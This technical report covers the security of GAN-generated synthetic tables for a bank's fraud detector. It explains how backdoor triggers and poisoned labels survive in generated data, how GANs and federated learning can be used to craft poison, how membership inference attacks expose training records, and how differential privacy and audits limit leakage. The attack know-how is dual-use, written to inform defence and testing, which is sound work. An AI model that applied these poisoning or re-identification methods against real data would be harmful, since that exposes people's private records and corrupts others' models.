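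These figures come from a targeted search rather than random samples. Chen and colleagues were studying how to reconstruct a model's training images, so they looked for latent vectors whose output a backdoored sign classifier would assign to each class. This search may favour images without the trigger. They also offer a proof that a properly trained GAN cannot produce backdoored images, but the proof is for a GAN trained on clean data. If the source data contains the trigger, the ideal generator reproduces it at its original rate.

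Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, found the opposite while looking for a way to trace deepfakes. They used a neural network to hide the same 100-bit code in every training image, then trained several GANs in the ordinary way. A decoder recovered at least 98% of the bits from the generated images in all but one case, where it recovered 93%. Image quality barely fell, with the FID of one GAN for faces rising from 14.09 to 14.38. But when they hid the code with two older methods, which alter the frequencies in a compressed image, the decoders got only 51% and 53% of the bits right, about the same as guessing.

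The share of marked items probably explains much of the difference. GAN training nominally minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source data and the generator's output. For a generator that reproduces everything except the trigger, this divergence is about 0.0035 if the trigger is in 1% of the source data, 0.216 if it is in half, and 0.693, the maximum, if it is in every item. For a generator that receives labels, the share within each class matters too. A trigger on every fraud is in only 1% of the bank's table, but it marks a whole class, like the stripes on every airplane, so the discriminator can detect when it is missing.

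The penalty applies only if the discriminator can detect the trigger, whether or not a person can. The neural network's code was hard for people to see but easy for a GAN to learn, while the older codes were not easy for a GAN to learn. In a related result, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, a theoretical paper from 2023, proves that a trigger succeeds in generators that turn an input into an output if the trigger changes something that never varies in the clean data. In the bank's table, that could be a currency column that always contains "EUR", though counting the values in that column would reveal a second currency.

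Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested tables. CTGAN may reproduce rare categories more readily than an image GAN reproduces rare patterns, because it samples categories by the logarithm of their frequency, so rare ones appear more often in training. To test this, the bank can make three copies of the source table and put an unused merchant code on 1 fraud in the first, 10 in the second and all 100 in the third. It can then train a generator on each copy and count how often the code appears in the output.

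### Using a GAN to make the poison

Wrong labels are often easy to find, and Bauer and Bindschaedler note that a simple classifier can pick out training images that look too different from their labelled class. A GAN can make poisoned data that is harder to notice. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) trained a generator against both a discriminator and the classifier they wanted to damage. One part of the loss rewards poisoned data that resembles genuine data, and the other rewards data that makes the classifier err. More damaging data tends to be easier to detect, so the attacker chooses how much weight to give each part.

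A GAN can also save time for an attacker who needs thousands of poisoned samples. Bauer and Bindschaedler report that a GAN made them over 200 times faster than traditional gradient methods.

PoisonGAN applies the idea to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the changes to its parameters. Suppose several banks train a fraud detector this way. An attacker inside one bank receives the shared model in every round and can use it as a discriminator to train a generator that imitates the other banks' data. The attacker mislabels the generated data, trains the shared model on it and sends in the changes. The other banks can't inspect the mislabeled data because it never leaves the attacker's systems.

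More recent attacks also target generators. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) describes almost invisible changes to training images that give an image generator a hidden behaviour while its ordinary output stays realistic.

An insider at the bank who can edit labels can poison the data without a GAN. GAN-made poison is mainly a concern when someone screens the data, because its main strength is evading detection.

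### Provenance records and signatures

The first safeguard is a record of where the data came from and who changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives detailed advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends this advice to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

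The method relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a checksum that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. A signature links that checksum to the person who signed it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise signing the original data, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and keeping a log that people can add to but not delete from. Before each training run, the team should verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails.

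The bank should sign the source table, the generator's code and settings, the trained generator, the random seed and the synthetic rows. An auditor who is allowed to see the real data can then regenerate the rows from the signed generator and seed, using the same software and hardware, and compare the hashes. This would reveal whether someone added noise or doubled numbers after generation, and the outside firm could rely on the result without seeing any real payments.

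Hashes also help protect against tampering with images from the web. Public image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, an attacker can often buy enough of these domains to poison a collection for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. If the curator recorded each image's hash when compiling the list, a team can discard any image that has changed since.

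None of this helps if the data was false when someone signed it. A customer's false fraud report, for example, is still a genuine record of what the customer said. A bank that wants to mislead a competitor can sign a corrupted table, and the signature proves only that the bank sent it. The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free of *known* compromised data, but that doesn't cover poisoned data the supplier has missed.

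### A trusted real test set

A firm with some real payments of its own can use them to test a detector trained on the synthetic table. The test catches severe damage from any source, including an owner who signs false data, but smaller losses are hard to detect. Suppose a detector trained on an untampered table would be right 85% of the time. The average loss that Liu and colleagues found for a neural network after flipping 10% of the labels would lower this to about 82.6%. With 300 test payments, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance, and the firm wouldn't know that the figure should have been 85%.

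A backdoor may cause no drop in a model's measured performance. *CatBack* (2025), on backdoors in tabular data, counts an attack as successful only if accuracy on clean data stays nearly unchanged. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) lists unchanged validation metrics among the attacker's aims.

Investigators should also confirm the labels on the test payments independently. If the customer who reported groceries as fraud appears in both the source table and the test set, a detector that has learned the mistake will score better than one that hasn't. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend training and evaluation sets that don't overlap, but separate rows can still contain the same person's false reports.

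### Anomaly and trigger scans

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend using anomaly detection to remove suspicious items before training. The bank should scan the real table before training the generator, because the generator may turn ten unusual rows into 100 similar ones, which no longer look unusual. A person should review each flagged row, since automatic deletion could also remove the three charity frauds.

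Scans of single rows can't detect a forged link between columns, because every row looks plausible. For most tables, a defender can realistically know how often every pair of features occurs together, though Mohus and colleagues disagree. A table with 88 columns has 3,828 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. An attacker could instead forge a link among three columns, and the same table has 109,736 sets of three to check.

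Finding something to compare the counts with is harder. The bank can use a signed table from an earlier year. An outside firm can ask the bank for its counts, but a dishonest bank could falsify those too, and very small counts might identify customers.

Comparisons over time can also miss slow attacks. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt ones an attack, but an attacker who filed one false report a week would cause changes that look like drift. The agencies also concede that subtle edits are hard to defend against when they look valid to human reviewers but affect what a model learns.

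Trigger scans search the finished detector for signals that change its answer. For tabular data, the bank can take confirmed frauds, replace one value at a time with every other value in that column, and look for a value that makes the detector approve most of them. This finds a trigger such as a single merchant code, but misses one that needs a particular combination of merchant, hour and amount.

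### Limits on the synthetic share

The last safeguard is to limit how many synthetic rows the detector trains on. If the bank added 100 synthetic frauds instead of 900, they would make up half of the fraud rows instead of 90%, so errors in them would have less influence. A backdoor can survive this limit, since classifiers in Lu and colleagues' experiments learned the trigger even when some of their training images were real. An outside firm that receives only synthetic data can't use this safeguard.

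The limit also does little against poison already in the source table. If 10 of the bank's 100 recorded frauds are false and the generator preserves the proportions, 10% of the fraud rows are false whether the bank adds 100 synthetic fraud rows or 900.

For the same reason, one recommendation from the NSA, CISA and FBI can backfire. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, for example by making slight variations of existing items. But a GAN trained on the poisoned table also makes variations of the poisoned rows. The extra rows help only if they come from data the bank has already checked.

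The agencies also suggest training several different models and using their majority answer, so that poison affecting only a few of them doesn't decide the outcome. If one generator supplies all the models, the same poison can affect them all. The bank would need a separate generator for each model, trained on a separate part of the real data. With five generators, each would have about 20 frauds to learn from, and at least two would have no charity frauds.

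## Testing whether the synthetic data reveals the real records

Signatures and anomaly scans help show whether someone has altered a synthetic table, but not whether the table reveals who was in the real one. A bank that wants to send its synthetic fraud records to an outside firm has to test for that separately, usually by attacking its own data before sharing it.

### How a generator leaks without copying

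A generator can leak information about a real row without ever producing an exact copy of it, because it learns from a discriminator trained on that row. Suppose one of the bank's 100 frauds is a payment of 7,312 euros to a Lisbon hotel at 3 a.m., and no other payment looks like it. The discriminator trains on this row in every pass through the data and learns to rate similar payments as real. The generator can then lower its loss by producing night-time payments of about 7,300 euros to Lisbon hotels. If the bank had left the row out, the generator would have been unlikely to produce any.

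A leak is the part of the generator's output that depends on which customers were in the training table. A general pattern, such as most fraud happening online, is not a leak, because removing any one customer would hardly change it. *TAMIS* (2025) describes the leak as extra density, meaning that synthetic rows cluster around overfitted training records more than they would if the generator had estimated the population perfectly.

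Records in rare classes are probably more exposed, and CTGAN's logarithmic sampling may make this worse. When CTGAN conditions on the fraud column, it samples each of the bank's fraud records about 50 times as often as each legitimate one, which gives the discriminator many more chances to memorise the fraud records.

### What an attacker learns from membership

van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, give the example of an insurance company that gets hold of a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset. The company already has an applicant's age, blood values and medication. If it can work out that the applicant's record helped to train the generator, it learns that the applicant probably has cancer.

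The attack shows only why someone was in the real table and doesn't reconstruct unknown people from the synthetic one. Exposing that reason matters a great deal for a cancer registry and much less for a table of all bank account holders. In *LOGAN*, the first study of these attacks on generative models, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) mention a face generator trained on a database of criminals, where membership would reveal a criminal record. They add that a regulator could legitimately use the same attack to check whether a company had trained a model on personal data without a legal basis.

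To measure the risk, a tester mixes records that were in the training data (members) with records from the same population that were not (non-members). The attack gives each record a score. The most common summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

### Distance to the closest record

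The simplest attack measures how far a candidate record is from the nearest synthetic row and treats a short distance as a sign that the record was in the training data. It works badly because ordinary records are close to some row in any realistic table. For example, a 38-euro supermarket payment will have a near neighbour among the synthetic rows whether or not it was in the training data.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, corrected for this by subtracting a second distance. In the version for tables, with synthetic rows $S$ and reference rows $R$ (real rows from the same population that the generator never trained on), the calibrated distance is

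$$d_{\text{cal}}(x) = \min_{s \in S} d(x,s) \;-\; \min_{r \in R} d(x,r)$$

and a low value suggests membership. If the supermarket payment is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour in both tables, its calibrated distance is 0. If the Lisbon payment is 2 from the nearest synthetic row but 6 from the nearest reference row, its calibrated distance is −4. The plain distance would have picked the supermarket payment.

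Chen and colleagues replaced the reference rows with the output of a second generator trained on other data. Against a GAN trained on the records of 2,048 intensive-care patients, the correction raised the attack's AUC from 0.68 to 0.84. The sign is worth checking in any code based on a later paper, *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), because the formula printed there counts distance from the reference rows as evidence against membership.

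Hayes and colleagues had tried a cruder distance attack that averaged each candidate's distance to many generated images. They found it no better than guessing. Averaging probably hides the one generated image that is suspiciously close to the candidate.

### The density ratio

DOMIAS, the method of van Breugel and colleagues, compares densities instead of distances. It estimates how densely the synthetic rows cluster around a candidate, $p_G(x)$, and how densely real records in general do, $p_R(x)$, and scores the candidate by the ratio:

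$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

If the generator had learned the population exactly, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and the attacker would learn nothing. A high ratio means the generator produces too many rows of this kind, which is how overfitting appears in the synthetic data.

Several earlier attacks used only the numerator of this fraction. But a peak in the synthetic data may reflect a memorised record or a real peak in the population, and an attacker can't tell which from the synthetic data alone. Density also depends on the units. The invented figures below compare a 10-euro payment with a 1,000-euro one, first by amount and then by the natural logarithm of the amount, a common way to store payments.

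| | 10-euro payment | 1,000-euro payment |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic density, per euro | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Synthetic density, per unit of log amount | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reference density, per euro | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Reference density, per unit of log amount | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ratio, in either unit | 1 | 4 |

An attacker who looks only at synthetic density would pick the small payment if amounts are measured in euros and the large one if they are measured in logarithms. An attacker who uses the ratio would pick the large payment either way, because changing the scale multiplies both densities at a given payment by the same factor.

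The method needs reference data, which an attacker may already have. An insurer, for example, has its own customers' records, and a publisher can't control what other data is in circulation. Van Breugel and colleagues found that reference data still helped when it differed moderately from the training data, and that even a simple bell curve based on published statistics was better than having none. The density estimates are the method's weak point because small errors in $p_R$ produce large errors in the score. With little data, a simple smoothing method therefore works better than a neural network.

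An attacker who knows how the data was made can do more. *TAMIS* describes MAMA-MIA, an attack that replaces the general density estimates with the specific statistics that the generator probably copied from the training data. The attacker must know the type of generator and all its settings, which is a reason not to publish these details with the table.

### The discriminator as a detector

A GAN's own discriminator may be the best tool for attacking it. An overfitted discriminator gives higher scores to the real records it trained on than to other real records. Hayes and colleagues scored every candidate record with the discriminator and labelled the highest-scoring ones as training records, choosing as many as the training set contained. The table shows the share of the training records they found.

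| Attacker has | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Generated images only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Generated images, plus 30% of both the training and the other records | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

For the second row, they trained their own GAN on the target's output as if it were real data, and used the new GAN's discriminator as the detector. This took about 42 minutes. The attack in the third row assumes that the attacker already holds nearly a third of the training records. Van Breugel and colleagues reasonably object that this is itself a privacy breach.

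The discriminator figures come from GANs trained for a long time on small datasets. The face GAN was trained on 1,323 photographs, with up to 400 passes through them. One design, BEGAN, resisted the attack much better, and its discriminator identified only 19% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Dropout, which switches off random connections during training, also weakened the attack but slowed training.

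Normally nobody needs the discriminator once training ends. Developers sometimes publish it so others can fine-tune the model, and it may also remain in a saved checkpoint. The bank should delete it or guard it as strictly as the real table.

### How much access and training size matter

Chen and colleagues measured how much each additional piece of access helps an attacker. Their example was PGGAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN, trained on 20,000 photographs of faces.

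| Attacker has | How the attack works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images only | Find the closest of 20,000 images | 0.54 |
| Choice of latent vectors | Search for a vector that reproduces the candidate, by trial and error | 0.58 |
| The generator's file | The same search, guided by gradients | 0.68 |
| The whole GAN | Read the discriminator's score | 0.91 |

A buyer can use the same kind of search to look for hidden outputs in a suspicious generator. Here, the search can help show whether a face was in the training data, because a generator can usually reproduce a face it trained on more closely than a new one.

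These figures describe an easier task than usual, because each person's photographs were either all in the training set or all outside it, so the attacker could recognise the person and not only the picture. When Chen and colleagues picked the photographs at random instead, the AUC without calibration fell from 0.53 to 0.51 for generated images and from 0.59 to 0.54 for the generator's file. For the bank, testing by person may well be right, since one customer can appear in many payments.

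The size of the training set matters even more. The next table gives the AUC for a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, trained on growing numbers of intensive-care patients. Every column except the last uses the calibrated distance.

| Patients in training | Synthetic rows only | Generator's file | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
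| 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

As the training set grows, an attacker with only the synthetic rows goes from identifying the real records with certainty to doing little better than guessing. An attacker with access to the discriminator can identify nearly all of them at every size. The attack's success also depends on the GAN's design. Against MedGAN, which was built for health records, an attack using only synthetic rows had an AUC of just 0.55 when the model was trained on 1,024 patients.

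The bank's dataset has 10,000 rows, but only 100 are frauds. If the generator learns fraud mostly from those 100, the top of the table may be the better guide to their risk of exposure. None of these studies tested that case.

The amount of synthetic data makes less difference. The AUC for PGGAN was 0.51 with 64 generated faces and 0.55 with 100,000. Van Breugel and colleagues still advise publishers to consider how many rows they release, and to release them without the generator, since the rows alone are usually enough for the recipient's purposes.

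### Many attacks on many tables

A tester who runs a single attack may pick the wrong one. Ward and colleagues built a free library of 13 attacks and tested them on 48 public datasets and nine types of generator. All the attacks work from the synthetic rows, with or without reference data. The team reported the most successful attack for each synthetic table.

No attack was best on every synthetic table, and the most frequent winner, Gen-LRA, came first on only 25.4% of them. Gen-LRA measures how much better the reference data would fit the synthetic table if the candidate were added. Another strong attack, the Data Plagiarism Index, finds the candidate's nearest neighbours in the synthetic and reference tables combined, then divides the number of synthetic rows by the number of reference rows. If eight of the ten nearest are synthetic and two are reference rows, the score is 8/2 = 4. If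 the tables were the same size and there were no leak, the score would be about 1.

The table below shows the averages for five of the generators. Its last two columns give the share of members the attacker correctly identifies when it wrongly flags 10% or 0.1% of non-members as members.

| Generator | Type | AUC | At 10% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 15.4% | 2.8% |
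| Tab-DDPM | Diffusion | 0.548 | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | 0.551 | 16.6% | 3.0% |
| TabSyn | Diffusion on compressed rows | 0.569 | 18.6% | 4.4% |
| RealTabFormer | Language-model design | 0.594 | 22.4% | 5.4% |

An AUC of 0.544 is close to chance, but it does not show what happens to the few records with the highest scores. Suppose an insurer attacks a table made with CTGAN and has 10,000 candidates, 1,000 of whom were in the hospital's data.

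| False alarm rate | Members caught | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 154 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 14.6% |
| 0.1% | 28 of 1,000 | 9 of 9,000 | 75.7% |

At the looser setting, the insurer's identifications are correct only slightly more often than the 10% it would get by picking people at random. At the stricter setting, it misses almost everyone, but three in four of its identifications are correct. The 28 people it correctly identifies are still exposed, even though it misses the other 972.

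The result depends on what share of the candidates were members. If the same 1,000 were hidden among 100,000 candidates, the stricter setting would flag 28 members and 99 other people, so only 22% of the people flagged would be members. An insurer's applicants may well look more like this second pool.

### How far to trust the benchmark's figures

The 76% depends on a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which most of the benchmark's datasets were too small to measure. Ward and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset as non-members, up to 1,000 records. The median dataset in their list has about 2,300 rows, so it has about 230 non-members. One false alarm among 230 is a rate of 0.4%, so "0.1%" there means no false alarms. Only ten of the listed datasets are large enough to supply 1,000 non-members.

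Even with no false alarms among 230 people, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.3%. At that rate the insurer would accuse 117 of its 9,000 non-members along with the 28 members, and only 19% of its accusations would be right. The true share of correct accusations could be anywhere from 19% to 76%, or higher.

Reporting the best of many attacks causes a different problem, because some attack will do well by luck. On a dataset of 500 rows, 50 of them non-members, the best of ten attacks that scored people at random would average an AUC of about 0.57. Over all the datasets in the list, that average would be roughly 0.535, compared with 0.544 for CTGAN. The share of members caught without a false alarm is inflated in the same way. A single random attack would catch about 0.6% on average and the best of ten about 1.8%, compared with 2.8% for CTGAN.

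Those calculations assume that the ten attacks are independent. Real attacks examine the same rows in similar ways, so luck must account for less than calculated. But Ward and colleagues tried two of the attacks at six settings each, which increased the effect of luck. They argue for reporting the maximum because a real attacker could use any method. That reasoning is sound as long as the tester chooses the attack on one set of candidates and measures it on another. Otherwise the maximum mixes leakage with noise, and CTGAN's average doesn't show much leakage beyond the noise.

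The comparison between generators is more reliable, since luck should inflate all their scores by about the same amount. RealTabFormer's lead of 0.05 over CTGAN is therefore probably real. The difference of 0.004 between CTGAN and Tab-DDPM is too small to mean anything, so these results are no reason to prefer a GAN to that diffusion model for privacy. TabSyn, the other diffusion model, leaked somewhat more. Ward and colleagues also found that the generators with the best output tended to leak most, so CTGAN may seem safer partly because it imitates the data less well.

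The averages are a poor guide to any one table. CTGAN's 2.8% has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. A rate can't fall below zero, so a spread this wide implies many results near zero and a few much higher ones. PATE-GAN, which has a formal privacy guarantee, shows a similar spread. Some of the high results must come from small datasets, where chance has the most effect.

That also weakens the benchmark's finding that the AUC was higher for smaller training sets (a correlation of −0.239), because chance alone would produce some of that correlation. The intensive-care experiment is better evidence because only the size of the training set changed, and the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.56 as the set grew.

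### Why the usual distance measure fails

Instead of attack results, many papers on synthetic tables report a proportion based on the distance to the closest record. This compares each training row's distance to the synthetic data with its distance to a reference set. A value of 0.5 supposedly means that the synthetic rows are no closer to the training data than they should be.

Across Ward and colleagues' synthetic tables, this proportion correlated only weakly with the AUC of the best attack (0.225), accounting for about 5% of the variation in AUC. TabSyn and TVAE had the same average proportion, 0.758, but attackers who raised no false alarms identified 4.3% of TabSyn's members and 3.0% of TVAE's.

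The comparison makes the distance measure look a little worse than it is, because much of the variation in the AUC is due to chance and no measure could correlate with it very strongly. The sizes of the sets may also have distorted the proportion. The synthetic tables had eight times as many rows as the reference sets, so unless the calculation corrected for this, a training row's nearest neighbour would usually be synthetic even if nothing had leaked. That may be why all nine generators averaged between 0.74 and 0.77.

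In any case, the proportion is one number for the whole table and doesn't correspond to any attack. A synthetic table could contain exact copies of three customers' records and still have a proportion close to 0.5. Distances are useful for the narrower job of listing the synthetic rows closest to a real one so that someone can look at them.

### Who is most exposed

van Breugel and colleagues tested whether unusual people are easier to find. They trained TVAE on a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, in which people taking a particular kind of blood-pressure drug formed a clear minority. DOMIAS identified members of this group significantly more accurately than members of the general population. Most of the older attacks suggested that the group was *less* at risk, because they look for dense regions and the group sits in a sparse one.

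This result comes from one dataset and one generator, which wasn't a GAN, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere. A generator has few examples to learn a small group from, so each one has more influence on what it learns. The bank's three charity frauds are such a group. The bank's efforts to cover rare kinds of fraud therefore conflict with its efforts to protect the people involved. Deleting the unusual records would protect those people, but it would also recreate the gap in coverage.

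The case for synthetic data is that most attacks on most people fail. In a 2020 NeurIPS competition, no attacker beat random guessing on more than half of the datasets. Van Breugel and colleagues found that every attack's AUC fell to almost 0.5 when the training set was large. A real attacker such as an insurer also doesn't learn which of its guesses were right, as a tester does, so it can't easily choose a threshold that gives few false alarms.

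But a failed attack is weak evidence that synthetic data is safe. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute many of the early failures to attacks that did not properly use reference data, and they warn against using their own method to certify privacy. GANs are also not clearly better than older ways of disguising data. On a table of California housing, CTGAN and the Wasserstein GAN produced worse data than adding random noise to the real rows, for the same degree of leakage. TVAE did better than the GANs.

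### Running the test on the bank's table

The bank has to set aside non-members before it trains the generator, because it can't create them afterwards. Legitimate payments are plentiful, so it can hold back several thousand. It needs about 3,000 non-members with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. It should keep all of a customer's payments on the same side of the split.

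It then splits the candidates into two halves. It runs every attack in the library on the first half, which took Ward and colleagues about three minutes per table, and then measures only the best-performing attack on the second half. A useful control is to repeat the whole procedure with a second group of held-out payments labelled as members. Any "leak" there is noise, and the real result should be clearly above it.

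Frauds need a separate test, but the bank has little data for it. With 100 frauds in training and 100 held back, chance moves the AUC by about 0.04, so the test can't reliably detect a leak that gives an AUC below about 0.58. The bank should have someone look at the highest-scoring frauds individually. If it plans to release the generator as well as the rows, it must also run the attacks that use the generator's file.

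### When synthetic data counts as anonymous

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, but calling a table synthetic doesn't make it anonymous. Under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, this depends on whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The test covers the means available to other people as well as the publisher, including an insurer with its own records.

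The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Because the opinion concerns models, it applies directly to a generator that the bank releases but only by analogy to a table of synthetic rows.

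Neither text sets a maximum AUC or a minimum number of rows, so the bank needs a documented argument about its own table that covers who might attack it, what reference data they would have, which attacks the bank tried, and what happened to the most unusual records. An average AUC near 0.5 wouldn't be enough if the same test identified the Lisbon payment with confidence. The bank also needs a separate legal basis for training the generator, because that step used personal data even if the synthetic table is anonymous.

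## Training with differential privacy and auditing the guarantee

An attack test covers only the attacks the bank thought to try. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, notes that it is hard to predict every way someone might query a large dataset or link it to others. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure, so inspecting the finished rows cannot confirm it.

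### What the definition allows

Take two tables, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

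With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, one record can make a result at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant was in a hospital's table, the synthetic data can raise that estimate to at most 23%, and it can raise an estimate of 50% to at most 73%. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.27% of members. In the benchmark of Ward and colleagues, attacks on CTGAN, which has no such guarantee, caught about ten times that share, though luck probably contributed.

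A large $\delta$ makes the guarantee worthless. Suppose a program publishes each real record with probability 0.01 and does nothing else. It satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, yet it would publish about 100 of the bank's 10,000 payments. So $\delta$ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is a single payment, a customer with ten payments in the table gets a limit of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The bank should count all of a customer's payments as one record. Budgets add up, so five generators trained on the same table with $\varepsilon = 1$ each can have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 5.

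Under the post-processing property, anything computed from a differentially private result is also differentially private. A bank with a differentially private generator can therefore draw as many rows as it likes or publish the generator itself.

### Does a plain GAN already give a guarantee?

An ordinary GAN provides only a very weak differential privacy guarantee. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, a theoretical paper from 2021, proves that under some assumptions the output of such a GAN is differentially private with a $\delta$ that grows in proportion to $n/m$, where $n$ is the number of generated rows and $m$ is the number of training records. For 100 rows from 10,000 records, $\delta$ is of the order of 0.01. For the bank's 900 rows, it is of the order of 0.09. If the bank generated as many rows as it had records, $\delta$ would be of the order of 1, and the guarantee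 would offer almost no protection.

A program that exactly copied 100 random payments out of 10,000 would also have a $\delta$ of 0.01, because each payment has a 1% chance of appearing. The guarantee therefore can't distinguish a generator that has learned general patterns from one that has memorised its data. The paper also shows that the bound is tight under special conditions, so no proof could improve it in every case.

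The paper's second, more encouraging result is a limit on the AUC of a membership attack, presumably on its margin over the 0.5 of guessing. The limit shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of training records, so halving it requires 16 times as many records. If the generator learns fraud mostly from the bank's 100 frauds, the limit for those customers is about three times looser than for a generator that learns from all 10,000 payments. Both results concern the generated rows, so neither is a reason to publish the discriminator.

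### Adding noise to the discriminator's training

One way to build in a real guarantee is to change how the discriminator learns from real items. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each real item in the batch and shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit $C$. The trainer then adds the gradients together, adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, and updates the discriminator. The generator learns only from the discriminator, so post-processing extends the guarantee to it. The noise needed is roughly

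$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a given record is in the batch, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise, and so does training for four times as many steps.

The limit $C$ matters most for unusual records. The 7,312-euro payment to a Lisbon hotel might have a gradient ten times as long as an ordinary payment's, and shortening that gradient leaves the payment with no more influence than any other. This prevents the discriminator from memorising the payment but also makes rare kinds of fraud harder to learn.

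CTGAN's logarithmic sampling makes the problem worse because it raises $q$ for fraud records, and the noise has to be large enough to protect the records that are sampled most often.

A discriminator trained in this way is private too, unlike an ordinary GAN's.

### PATE-GAN, step by step

PATE-GAN, which Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, leaves the gradients alone and adds noise to votes. It adapts an earlier method called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which needs a public dataset for the voters to label. PATE-GAN has them label the generator's output instead. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, describe the procedure:

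1. Split the real table into parts that don't overlap. The original paper used one part for every 1,000 records, so the bank would have ten.
2. Train a separate discriminator, called a teacher, on each part, to tell its real rows from generated ones.
3. Generate new rows and have every teacher vote "real" or "generated" on each. Add random noise to both vote counts and label the row with whichever is larger.
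4. Train another discriminator, the student, on these generated rows and noisy labels.
5. Train the generator to fool the student. Repeat from step 2 until the accountant, a running total of the privacy spent, reaches the chosen $\varepsilon$.

Each payment is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides a change of one vote. The student never receives a real row, so it can be published with the generator, but the teachers can't.

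This protection greatly limits what the student can learn from a small table. Ganev and colleagues tested PATE-GAN with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a noise parameter of 0.001, which in the original PATE method means noise of around 1,000 votes. By the accountant's formula, $\varepsilon = 1$ then allows about 10,000 labels. If all ten of the bank's teachers agree, the noisy label is right only 50.25% of the time. Over 10,000 labels, that gives about 25 more correct labels than guessing, but chance alone shifts the count by about 50, so the student would learn practically nothing. Less noise wouldn't help much, because $\varepsilon = 1$ would then allow fewer labels.

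A table of 285,000 payments would have 285 teachers. If they all agreed, the label would be right 57% of the time, which gives about 700 more correct labels than guessing. PATE-GAN is therefore suited to large tables.

### Turning attack errors into a bound on ε

An auditor can test a claimed $\varepsilon$ by attacking the software. The auditor trains the generator many times, sometimes with a chosen record in the table and sometimes without it, and has an attack guess which from the synthetic rows. Let $\alpha$ be the share of runs without the record in which the attack wrongly reports it, and $\beta$ the share of runs with the record in which the attack misses it. The definition applies to the event "the attack reports the record", so

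$$1 - \beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1 - \beta - \delta}{\alpha}$$

Applying the definition to the event "the attack reports no record" gives a second bound, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exchanged. The auditor uses the larger of the two. Because the error rates are estimated from a limited number of runs, the auditor uses the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals in the formula.

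Suppose those upper ends are 0.05 for false positives and 0.5 for false negatives, and $\delta$ is negligible. The first bound is $\ln(0.5/0.05) = \ln 10$, about 2.3, and the second is $\ln(0.95/0.5)$, about 0.64. The true $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least 2.3, so a claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ is false. If the software had $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack with 5% false positives would catch the record at most 13.6% of the time, but this one caught it at least half the time.

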